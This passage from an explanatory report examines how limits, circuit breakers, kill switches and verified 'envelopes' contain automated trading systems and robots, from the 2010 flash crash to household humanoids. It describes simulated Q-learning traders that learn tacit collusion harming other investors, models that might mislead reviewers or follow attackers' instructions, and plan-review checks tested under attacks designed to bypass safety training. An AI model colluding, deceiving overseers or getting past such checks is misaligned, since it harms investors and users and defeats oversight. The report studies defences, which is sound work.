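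Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, began arriving late when the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The five-second pause had happened shortly before, so it is unclear which of the two helped. The researchers call this finding preliminary, but it suggests how monitors could make a crash worse. If one price feed is late for everybody, all the firms that suspend trading when their feeds disagree will stop at the same moment, and the market will lose those buyers even though each firm was correct to suspend.

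Links between markets may have failed too. Normally, when the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which spreads the selling over both markets. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down, so that the seller depended on buyers in one market. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) described how the same arbitrage had carried the shock to other markets earlier in the crash, and concluded that there was "no one culprit".

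A price limit on the selling program would probably have reduced the damage, so that program's badly designed limits partly caused the crash. But no limit on that program could have kept the other firms' buy orders in the market.

### Price bands and circuit breakers

Only an exchange or a regulator can stop a fall caused by everyone's combined orders. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

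Price bands later replaced this rule. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that the bands follow the share's average price over the preceding five minutes. If a share has averaged $40 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. When the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Such a band would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture.

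Market-wide circuit breakers halt all shares when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | another 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | no more trading that day |

The 2010 crash passed the 7% level at about 2:45 p.m., so today's rules would have halted the whole market for 15 minutes.

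### The mass halts of 24 August 2015

Price bands had a problem similar to that of individual firms' limits. On 24 August 2015, SPY was down more than 5% before the US market opened, and the E-mini had already reached its own 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The bands then triggered 1,278 trading halts in one day.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it trades below that value and selling the shares. That morning, nearly half of the shares that such funds held had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, because of safeguards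 meant to prevent a crash. Nobody could be sure what those funds were worth, so their prices fell until they reached their price bands and trading halted, on average about three times per fund.

Each halt correctly followed the rule for one security, but together the halts drove apart prices that depend on each other. The late openings don't explain everything, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products didn't halt at all. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24 but little consensus emerging* reports that a survey of fund providers, market makers and exchange officials found broad agreement that the rules should change, but no agreement on how to change them.

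### Selling ahead of a halt

A circuit breaker can also give traders a reason to sell sooner. Suppose the index is down 6.5% and an investor plans to sell shares this afternoon. If the index falls another half a percentage point, the investor can't sell for 15 minutes, so selling now is safer. If many investors reason this way, they cause the halt they wanted to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

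Theory supports the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled a market with a trading halt and found that the halt made the price more likely to reach the threshold once it was close. Data from real markets are less clear. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues studied Taiwan's daily limits on share prices. Prices rose noticeably faster as they approached the upper limit, but evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit, which matters more in a crash, was weak.

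China's stock market appears to have shown a strong magnet effect in January 2016. A new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes when the index fell 5% and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On 4 and 7 January, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% within minutes of reopening, and the regulator dropped the scheme after four days of trading. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to rush to sell. But the market had already been falling, and nobody knows how it would have behaved without the halts.

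American thresholds are further apart. In March 2020 the US circuit breakers stopped trading four times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The index didn't reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. This suggests that a halt doesn't necessarily cause a rush to the next threshold, but it doesn't show whether investors sold faster as the index approached the first.

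### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

The algorithms in these crashes mostly followed rules people had written, but algorithms that learn can also affect each other in ways nobody designed. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several traders know what an asset is worth and trade it repeatedly. If they buy a lot of an undervalued asset, the price rises and their advantage disappears. They would earn more if they all bought less, but each has a reason to buy a bit more than the others.

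The traders in the simulation were simple learning programs. Each used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each trade with profit $\pi$, the program updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The forgetting rate $\alpha$ sets how much the newest result counts, $\rho$ sets how much future profits count, and $s'$ is the next situation. The programs had access only to the previous price and the asset's previous and current values, and they couldn't communicate. They still learned to trade less aggressively, and they made higher profits than traders who competed with each other would have. The market became less liquid, and prices were less accurate.

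Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. In one, when there was little random trading by others and prices weren't very efficient, the programs learned a price trigger. If the price moved far from the expected level, they all traded aggressively for a while, which lowered everyone's profits. This threat kept each program from buying more.

With more random trading or more efficient prices, the cause was a learning error. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns either $30 or −$10 with equal probability, so $10 on average, while a cautious one always earns $6. The program starts with correct estimates, uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and ignores future profits. After one unlucky trade, its estimate for the aggressive strategy is

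$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0$$

The program then switches to the cautious strategy. It no longer tries the aggressive one, so it never corrects the estimate. A lucky trade would raise the estimate to $20, but the program would then keep trading aggressively until bad luck brought the estimate down. So it eventually gives up the better strategy. When all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more.

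A drop in random trading makes price-trigger collusion stronger but reduces the learning error, so a regulator would first have to know which of the two mechanisms is at work.

Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and it is far from a real market. It has only one asset, and its programs are very simple and all use the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that real firms might also use similar systems, because many build on the same underlying models. They also think no firm would gain by switching to a better algorithm, since the others would follow until nobody made much profit. But high-frequency traders did keep switching to faster systems as they competed on speed.

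Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". Without an agreement, it is hard to accuse anyone of breaking competition law. But other investors still trade at worse prices, whatever the behaviour is called. An auditor who examined any one of these programs would find only that it traded cautiously and never came near a limit.

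### Language models that react alike

Trading algorithms built on language models could herd, with many of them buying or selling at the same time because they interpret the same news in the same way. A reasoning model is far too slow for high-speed trading, but it can choose which shares to hold and leave the selling to a faster program. The 2010 crash also began with a slow decision that a program carried out.

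The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, is studying this with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how both respond to information and constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to the project's poster, they also want to test ways to influence this behaviour and see whether it gets worse under stress. The project was still under way in June 2026, when BIS described its aims but no results. The project covers portfolio choices rather than microsecond trading, so even clear results would apply only indirectly to high-frequency firms.

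### A kill switch for the whole market

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, took up the same problem in *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this "could change quickly". Her evidence is a review by an industry standards body, which gives the industry's own account of its practices.

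Breeden warned that AI agents could make a crisis worse if they respond to the same triggers in similar ways, especially if their objectives have drifted. She said that having a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank's simulations could therefore examine whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

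This was a research question rather than a plan, though the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes it sound more definite. According to the article, members of Parliament criticised the Bank and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. Both agreed in April to take steps, and a consortium they run with industry and academics is looking at governance for autonomous agents.

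A market-wide switch could stop all traders or only the AI systems. Stopping only the AI systems could make a crash worse, because they may be buying as well as selling. Suppose traders want to sell 1,000 contracts and buy 900, and AI systems account for 600 of the sales and 700 of the purchases. With the AI systems off, the remaining traders want to sell 400 contracts and buy 200, so the excess of sales grows from 100 contracts to 200. The exchange would also need to identify AI orders reliably, which is hard because many firms combine trained models with hand-written rules.

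Stopping everyone avoids these problems, and existing circuit breakers already do it when prices fall far enough. A new switch would add something only if it acted earlier, on signs of faulty behaviour instead of a price. Then someone would have to decide quickly on uncertain evidence, and a false alarm would close the whole market. As with a single firm's kill switch, investors couldn't reduce their positions. Related markets abroad that stayed open could have the same trouble as the funds in August 2015. A switch that can close a national market is also an attractive target for hackers, and Breeden named cyberattacks as her most immediate concern.

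### What a regulator would have to observe

In the example with five funds, each fund knows only its own threshold. A regulator that knew all five could add up how many shares the funds would sell as the price fell: 400,000 at $95, 800,000 by $93.10 and 2 million by $87.40. It could then compare these totals with the number of shares investors are ready to buy. The funds have good reason not to share their thresholds with each other, because a competitor that knew them could push the price down to trigger the sales.

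Thresholds change and firms improvise in a crisis, so the regulator also needs to know how firms would react to each other. To study this, the Bank of England has run multi-round simulations in which financial firms say what they would do, learn what the others did and respond again. This works for decisions that take hours or days. For algorithms, the regulator would have to run the firms' actual programs together in a simulated market, and firms would be reluctant to hand them over.

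During trading, the information that could warn of a crash is spread over several markets. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* argues that regulators should watch cross-market arbitrage more closely, because its breakdown may give a few seconds' warning. To do this, a regulator would need live order data for futures, funds and shares, timestamped by synchronised clocks. The US Consolidated Audit Trail can't provide this, because it leaves out futures, where the 2010 crash began, and its records aren't fully linked until days later.

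For learning systems, the regulator would also need to know which firms depend on the same models, data and suppliers. The firms may not know this themselves, because two funds can buy trading signals from different companies without realising that both companies use the same language model. The regulator would therefore have to question the suppliers as well as the funds.

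## Whether envelope-based assurance is adequate

The strongest argument for an envelope is that a small verified component, such as the speed limiter in a robot's drives, can limit what a large model can do even when nobody can verify the model itself. The limit holds even if the model misreads the scene, follows an attacker's instructions or tries to hurt someone, provided it can't alter the drives. Per-action review offers no such guarantee, because a capable model might mislead its reviewer.

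*Containment Verification* (2026) makes this argument for software agents. It proves properties of the layer between a model and its tools, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the model's goals match its developers'. The proof covers only properties expressible in terms of the requested action, its arguments and the system's state. It also leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware behaviour, all of which matter in a hard real-time system.

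A proof can also succeed without protecting anyone. Suppose an engineer proves that the arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s while the signal "person present" is on, but nobody has connected a sensor to that signal. The property holds, but the signal never turns on, so the speed limit never applies. *Containment Verification* reports a gap of this kind in its own method and recommends checking that the conditions that trigger each safety property can occur.

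### Four conditions

An envelope protects people only if four conditions hold:

- Someone can express the harm in variables that the system measures. A collision is a distance of zero, but no field in an order records a false impression of demand.
- The system knows those variables in time to act on them. Cruise's car had the wrong location for the pedestrian, so it drove on.
- A safe fallback exists. A robot arm can stop, but a humanoid without power falls over.
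- The system, or someone watching it, notices when it leaves the conditions it was certified for, for example when a visitor's child enters a cell approved for trained adults.

Better sensors, brakes and monitors make it easier to measure the state, stop safely and detect changes, but they don't help if nobody can specify in numbers what the system should avoid.

### A hot pan within every limit

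Suppose a household robot carries a frying pan from the stove at 0.2 m/s. A six-year-old reaches for the pan, and the robot lowers it and opens its gripper when it senses her pull. The robot's speed, force and position stay within their limits, but the child burns her hands. Researchers call what is missing semantic safety, which depends on what the objects are, who the people are and what is likely to happen next.

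*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) presents ASIMOV, a large test of semantic safety built at Google DeepMind. The researchers generated undesirable situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. A model judges whether an action is acceptable, and its score is the share of its answers that match human judgements. The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, and used software to amend rules that were too crude. The best score with a generated constitution was 84.3%.

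Google DeepMind then trained its robot-reasoning model on questions of this kind. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the model performed similarly to the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash on the scenes and injury reports. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced an upgraded test, ASIMOV-2.0, which covers more of the rare injuries, includes questions about how severe a risk is, and adds generated videos and tasks with physical constraints.

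These tests measure whether a model recognises danger, but a robot must also recognise it at the right moment and act on it. For example, a model can correctly answer a question about a hot pan and still hand one to someone.

The scores also fall far short of what engineers accept for a safety function. Suppose a home robot hands over 200 objects a day, and one handover in 1,000 is dangerous. A checker that catches 95% of the dangerous handovers and refuses 5% of the harmless ones would refuse about ten harmless ones a day. It would let a dangerous one through about once in 100 days, or 2,400 hours. The usual limit for an industrial robot's safety function is one dangerous failure in a million hours.

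Google's robots combine both kinds of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts, and lower-level systems that handle hazards such as collisions. The lower-level systems enforce their limits whatever the model does. But the protection against handing over the pan depends on the model's judgement, so the strongest argument for an envelope doesn't apply to it.

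### Turning meaning into constraints

A designer could try to prevent the hot-pan accident with a fixed check that forbids the robot to hand a person less than 1.4 metres tall anything that its infrared thermometer measures above 45 °C. This would stop the robot from handing a child the hot pan, but it could still give the child a kitchen knife or leave the pan at the edge of the table. It would also refuse to pass a warm plate to an adult in a wheelchair. Every correction needs another measurement, such as sharpness or age, and many of those measurements need their own neural network.

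Instructions leave out much that people take for granted. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "run the experiment" doesn't specify the quantities of chemicals or which anomaly requires an evacuation. It recommends translating such instructions into named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time, with independent hardware limits on the devices.

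Language models can help with the translation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a system called Lang2LTL that turns navigation commands into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A planner can then find a route that provably obeys the formula. Another method converts a generated robot program into a diagram of states and transitions and checks every path through it against safety rules.

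The weak point is that the formula may not express what the person meant. The survey cites a case study by Ramani and colleagues in which GPT-5 usually wrote formally correct models, but it remained unresolved whether they captured the intended meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews 38 studies, likewise finds that translations into formal rules are mostly well formed but often wrong in meaning, and warns that verification built on them can give false assurance. For example, a rule that checks for children only when the robot picks up the pan is valid logic, but it misses a child who comes in later.

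*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the specification bottleneck. It proposes letting a language model suggest rules, but treating each one as a candidate until it has been through consistency checks, tests and human review. This should catch contradictions and some missing exceptions, but it can't show that the list of rules is complete, because a rule nobody proposed produces no contradiction.

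Even good constraints may not produce good behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of agents carrying out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. The same problem appeared in the robot filter that prevented violations by keeping the arm almost still.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Researchers disagree about how strong a guarantee can be once a system acts in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The safe set of a robot arm is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion and an assumed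 range of human movement, and its specification is a minimum distance from people.

Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers used formal tools to rule out design errors in its landing software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

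Nora Ammann quotes this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantee concerns a model, but argues that a model can be imprecise and still be sound, meaning that it contains no false statements. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49.

This works well for a worker's position. A model that lets her move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s covers everything she does unless she runs, and it needs no theory of why she moves. For the child in the kitchen, a sound model would have to assume that she may do anything with any object she gets. The robot could then give her only things that are harmless however she uses them. That rule is usable, but it excludes most help with cooking. A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises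 the related question of how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

A sound envelope has to refuse every unsafe action, but it doesn't have to permit every safe one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for systems that decide which AI agents may run. A theorem of this kind is less of an obstacle to envelopes than it seems, because it limits how useful the permitted actions can be and leaves open whether they are safe.

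Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough with a form of the Simplex architecture in which the verifier looks only about two steps ahead. Jäger and colleagues' test of a delivery robot supports both of them. The lookahead that satisfied the equations was too short for the real robot, but three-quarters of a second was enough.

Some of the disagreement is about what "guarantee" means. Dickson says the approach's supporters believe in failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so a proof could show that the chance of harm stays below some number. Someone must then justify the probabilities in the world model, and test hours alone can't support very small ones. Runtime monitoring remains useful because a guarantee depends on assumptions, and the monitor checks whether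 they still hold. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore goes too far in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, "would be entirely pointless" with a real guarantee, but it is a fair complaint about the approach's name.

The two sides agree more about where the approach works than their language suggests. Ammann recommends it for domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, and considers it less suitable where outcomes depend on what individual people do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard this as a substitute for work on AI safety. By Ammann's standard, a servo loop and a position limit are good candidates for proof, but a robot's behavior in a kitchen is a poor one.

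The largest public programme on the approach, Safeguarded AI, has also changed direction. Dalrymple launched the programme, which the British research agency ARIA funds. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), he said that it would no longer narrowly target the control of physical systems and would also build tools for verifying software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity as the main application. It attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI, not to a failure of physical guarantees. The change still moves effort towards software, where a model can match the real system much more closely.

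Zheng and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They expect testing and verification to leave a gap, because open environments always contain something unforeseen, and they cover that gap with a runtime envelope that has a verified backup controller. They think a system can be safe enough to deploy even if no one has verified its large model. They also warn against merging proofs, test results and field data into a single confidence score, since each rests on different assumptions. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own.

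### Standing permission and the particular act

An envelope is a standing permission that defines which kinds of order a market maker may send, but not whether a particular order is right at that moment. Mehdi Shajari argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that a system has to treat these as separate questions. For example, a trading agent that may place orders of up to $10,000 still needs clearance for an $8,000 order, and the compliance department can withdraw that clearance while the order is queued.

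Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority. An order approved under version 41 carries that number. If markets then become more volatile than in the agent's tests, the firm's policy may cut the limit, which creates version 42. The gateway compares the two numbers and rejects the old order. This comparison is a fixed check, so a fast system could do it before every action. A robot could use the same method for action chunks. A chunk computed while the cell was empty would become invalid as soon as someone came in, even if the arm had completed only ten of the chunk's 50 motions.

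For a market maker, though, a current version number shows only that the general permission is still valid. Nobody clears its orders one by one, so the gateway has no approval to look up for a particular order. Shajari tested the method only in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker, and hasn't yet built the part that handles a withdrawn clearance. He also concedes that writing a requirement into the rules doesn't provide protection if nobody can observe whether it is met.

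Permissions can also fail to carry over from one step to the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a document but not necessarily to send it to someone else. Similarly, permission to pick up a pan doesn't include permission to give it to whoever asks. Combinations of permitted actions are harder still. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking whether any two permitted tools would together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything prevents this. They find that this question can't be answered satisfactorily for most current deployments. A home robot may be allowed to switch on the stove and to leave the kitchen, but doing both creates a fire risk.

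Models do not always recognise when they need specific approval. In a controlled part of *DelegationBench* (2026), models received a standing policy and a task and could either act or ask. They responded correctly in about 90% of trials when the policy gave permission. When it didn't, and they should have asked, they were right in only 65 to 80%, depending on how strictly the researchers scored the models' questions. Even if a model asked when it should, a system with a millisecond deadline couldn't wait for the reply.

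### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers of protection gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. If a robot's safety filter and its monitor each fail in one dangerous approach in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in one dangerous approach in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause they share, such as a dirty camera lens. Reliability engineers call this share $\beta$. With a failure probability of $p$ for each layer, the probability that both fail is approximately

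$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.05 \times 0.001 + (0.95 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.000051$$

That is about one approach in 20,000, roughly 50 times worse than the multiplication suggested. A third layer that uses the same camera barely helps:

| Layers | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

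A mistaken assumption can do more damage than a shared sensor, because it affects every layer at once. The filter, the monitor and the certified distance all rely on the assumption that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s. Suppose somebody does in one approach in 1,000, and a tenth of those approaches end in a collision because the arm brakes too late. Adding more layers that rely on the same assumption can't bring the collision rate below one approach in 10,000.

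A trading firm can have the same problem with a price feed. Suppose the feed freezes at $100 while the real price falls to $93. The algorithm keeps buying at around $100, and the price collar passes every order because it takes its reference price from the same feed. By the time the position reaches its limit of $50 million, the firm owns 500,000 shares and has lost $3.5 million. The automatic stop at a loss of $500,000 never triggers, because the monitor also values the shares at $100. A second feed would reveal the fault, unless both vendors get their data over the same line.

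The four measures are less independent than they look. Certification supplies the numbers that the hard limits and the monitor enforce, and an auditor who checks the log against those numbers will repeat any mistake in them. Auditing happens only after the session, so its failure rate shouldn't be multiplied with the others.

Zheng and colleagues propose a design that deliberately shares even more. Testing, verification and monitoring all use one symbolic world model, an explicit list of the objects around the machine and how they relate. This makes the evidence consistent and lets developers use a failed test to improve the monitor. But if the world model omits a pedestrian, all three processes can work correctly and still miss her. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want each entry in the model to include its uncertainty and origin. That helps if the perception system registers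 the pedestrian with some uncertainty, but not if it never detects her.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a similar failure in a warehouse. A robot has an outdated map that shows a blocked aisle as free. The instruction "move to the target pallet" passes a check because it is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the motion because it uses the same map. The paper, whose author runs a company in this field, recommends a separate check on whether the robot's picture of its surroundings is reliable enough to act on. This check must use a source other than the map.

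Designers can reduce shared failures by using different physical principles and different suppliers. In a robot, a laser scanner doesn't depend on the camera's lighting, and a speed limit in the drives works without either sensor. In trading, an exchange's drop copy doesn't depend on the firm's own trade records. But nobody can measure $\beta$ accurately for a new system, because shared failures are so rare that even a long test may contain none.

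### Reviewing plans and slowing the system down

If the envelope can't capture what an act means, a reviewer may still be able to judge the robot's plan, such as "take the pan to the child", before the robot moves. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports work by Ravichandran and colleagues on a check of this kind. Under the worst attacks designed to get past a model's safety training, the check cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from over 92% to below 3%.

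This is a large improvement, although a safety function that let through up to 3% of dangerous cases would be unacceptable. Plan review also misses changes during the motion. For example, the robot may have approval to take the pan to an adult when the child runs up and grabs it. A fixed rule could cancel the approval whenever a new person comes within reach, combining the reviewer's judgement with a check fast enough to work during the motion.

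Compliance staff who review a market maker's strategy can reject an algorithm designed to place orders only to cancel them, but they are less likely to recognise a learned algorithm that has developed this pattern without being designed to.

Slowing the whole system down would leave more time for review. In trading this means changing the market's rules. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* proposes frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval $\tau$ and then matches them all at one price. If a firm takes $R$ longer than its rivals to respond, this hurts it only when news arrives in the last part of the interval. The share of news affected is roughly

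$$\frac{R}{\tau}$$

With an auction every 100 milliseconds, a firm that added a one-millisecond check would act too late on about 1% of the news. In today's continuous trading, a firm with the same delay loses nearly every race. Batch auctions would therefore make thorough fixed checks practical. For a half-second review by a model, auctions would have to be 50 seconds apart to keep the disadvantage at 1%, unless all firms had to review their orders. Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction about every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. At that pace, a firm using the half-second review would act too late on 10% of the news.

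A speed bump delays orders without grouping them. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds, and uses the time to update the prices of certain standing orders. This protects those orders from sniping, but gives the sending firm no time for review, because if the firm takes longer to decide, its order still arrives later than its rivals' orders. The exchange itself could run more checks during the delay, which is long enough for over 20 decisions by a rule engine like Tallam's, at 15 microseconds each.

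For robots, the benefit of slowing down depends on what else is moving. The warehouse robot in Or's example travels at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs 0.95 metres to stop. At half the speed, even with a half-second review added to its reaction time, it needs only

$$0.6 \times 0.75 + \frac{0.6^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.76 \text{ m}$$

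A slow robot with a reviewer can stop in less space than a fast robot without one if the obstacle is stationary, such as a pallet. This advantage shrinks or disappears if a person is walking towards the robot. Lower speed also makes impacts gentler, but it doesn't make a burn from a hot pan less severe.

### Restricting use and making someone pay

Restricting where a system operates is often the most effective alternative. If a robot arm is fenced off, its safety system doesn't have to predict what a person is about to do, which is difficult. It only has to detect whether the gate is open, and two switches on the gate can do that within milliseconds. The fence also removes most semantic hazards, since nobody is inside for the arm to hand anything to. However, the arm can't do any job that needs a person next to it.

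Liability gives the manufacturer or trading firm a reason to look for hazards that no regulator has listed, including those nobody can yet express as a limit, though it doesn't prevent any particular action. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. But it covers injury and property damage, not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help investors who traded at prices distorted by a faulty algorithm.

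Liability is also a weak incentive if the damage could exceed what the firm owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a $50 million accident by one percentage point. It prevents an average of $500,000 in damage a year, so it is worth buying. But a firm with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves the firm at most $50,000 a year, and the firm has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance would correct this if the insurer charged a premium that matched the risk, but such a premium is hard to set for a system without an accident record.

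### Three systems compared

The four conditions give very different results for an arm in a cage, a humanoid in a home and a market maker:

| Condition | Caged arm | Household humanoid | Market maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can express the harm in measured variables | Yes: a person inside the fence while the arm has power | Partly: impacts yes, a hot pan or the wrong medicine no | Partly: the firm's own losses yes, manipulation and a market crash no |
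| The system knows the state in time | Yes: gate switches and joint sensors | Often not: people and objects hide one another | Mostly for its own orders, much less for other firms' |
| A safe fallback exists | Yes: braking and removing the torque | Not reliably: it has to sit down before losing power | Partly: it can cancel orders but keeps its position |
| Someone or something notices a departure from certified conditions | Mostly: the cell rarely changes, and inspections find worn brakes | Rarely: every home differs and changes daily | Partly: price feeds that disagree are easy to detect, new behaviour by other traders is not |

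The envelope adequately protects people from injury by the caged arm, whatever policy controls it, and switching to a more capable model would not weaken the fence. The remaining risks are ordinary, such as a technician bypassing the gate switch to save time.

For the market maker, whether an envelope is adequate depends on whose losses count. A well-built envelope can keep a runaway algorithm from ruining the firm, and Knight's failure shows what can happen without one. It protects other investors much less, because manipulation or a chain of sales can harm them without any one firm exceeding its limits.

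The household humanoid doesn't fully meet any of the conditions. Speed and force limits would still prevent many injuries, so a manufacturer should fit them, but they can't support a claim that the robot is safe around children. The manufacturer could make a stronger claim for a narrower product, such as a robot on a wheeled base that folds laundry in one room while nobody is at home. The manufacturer would then have to show that the robot notices when someone comes home early.
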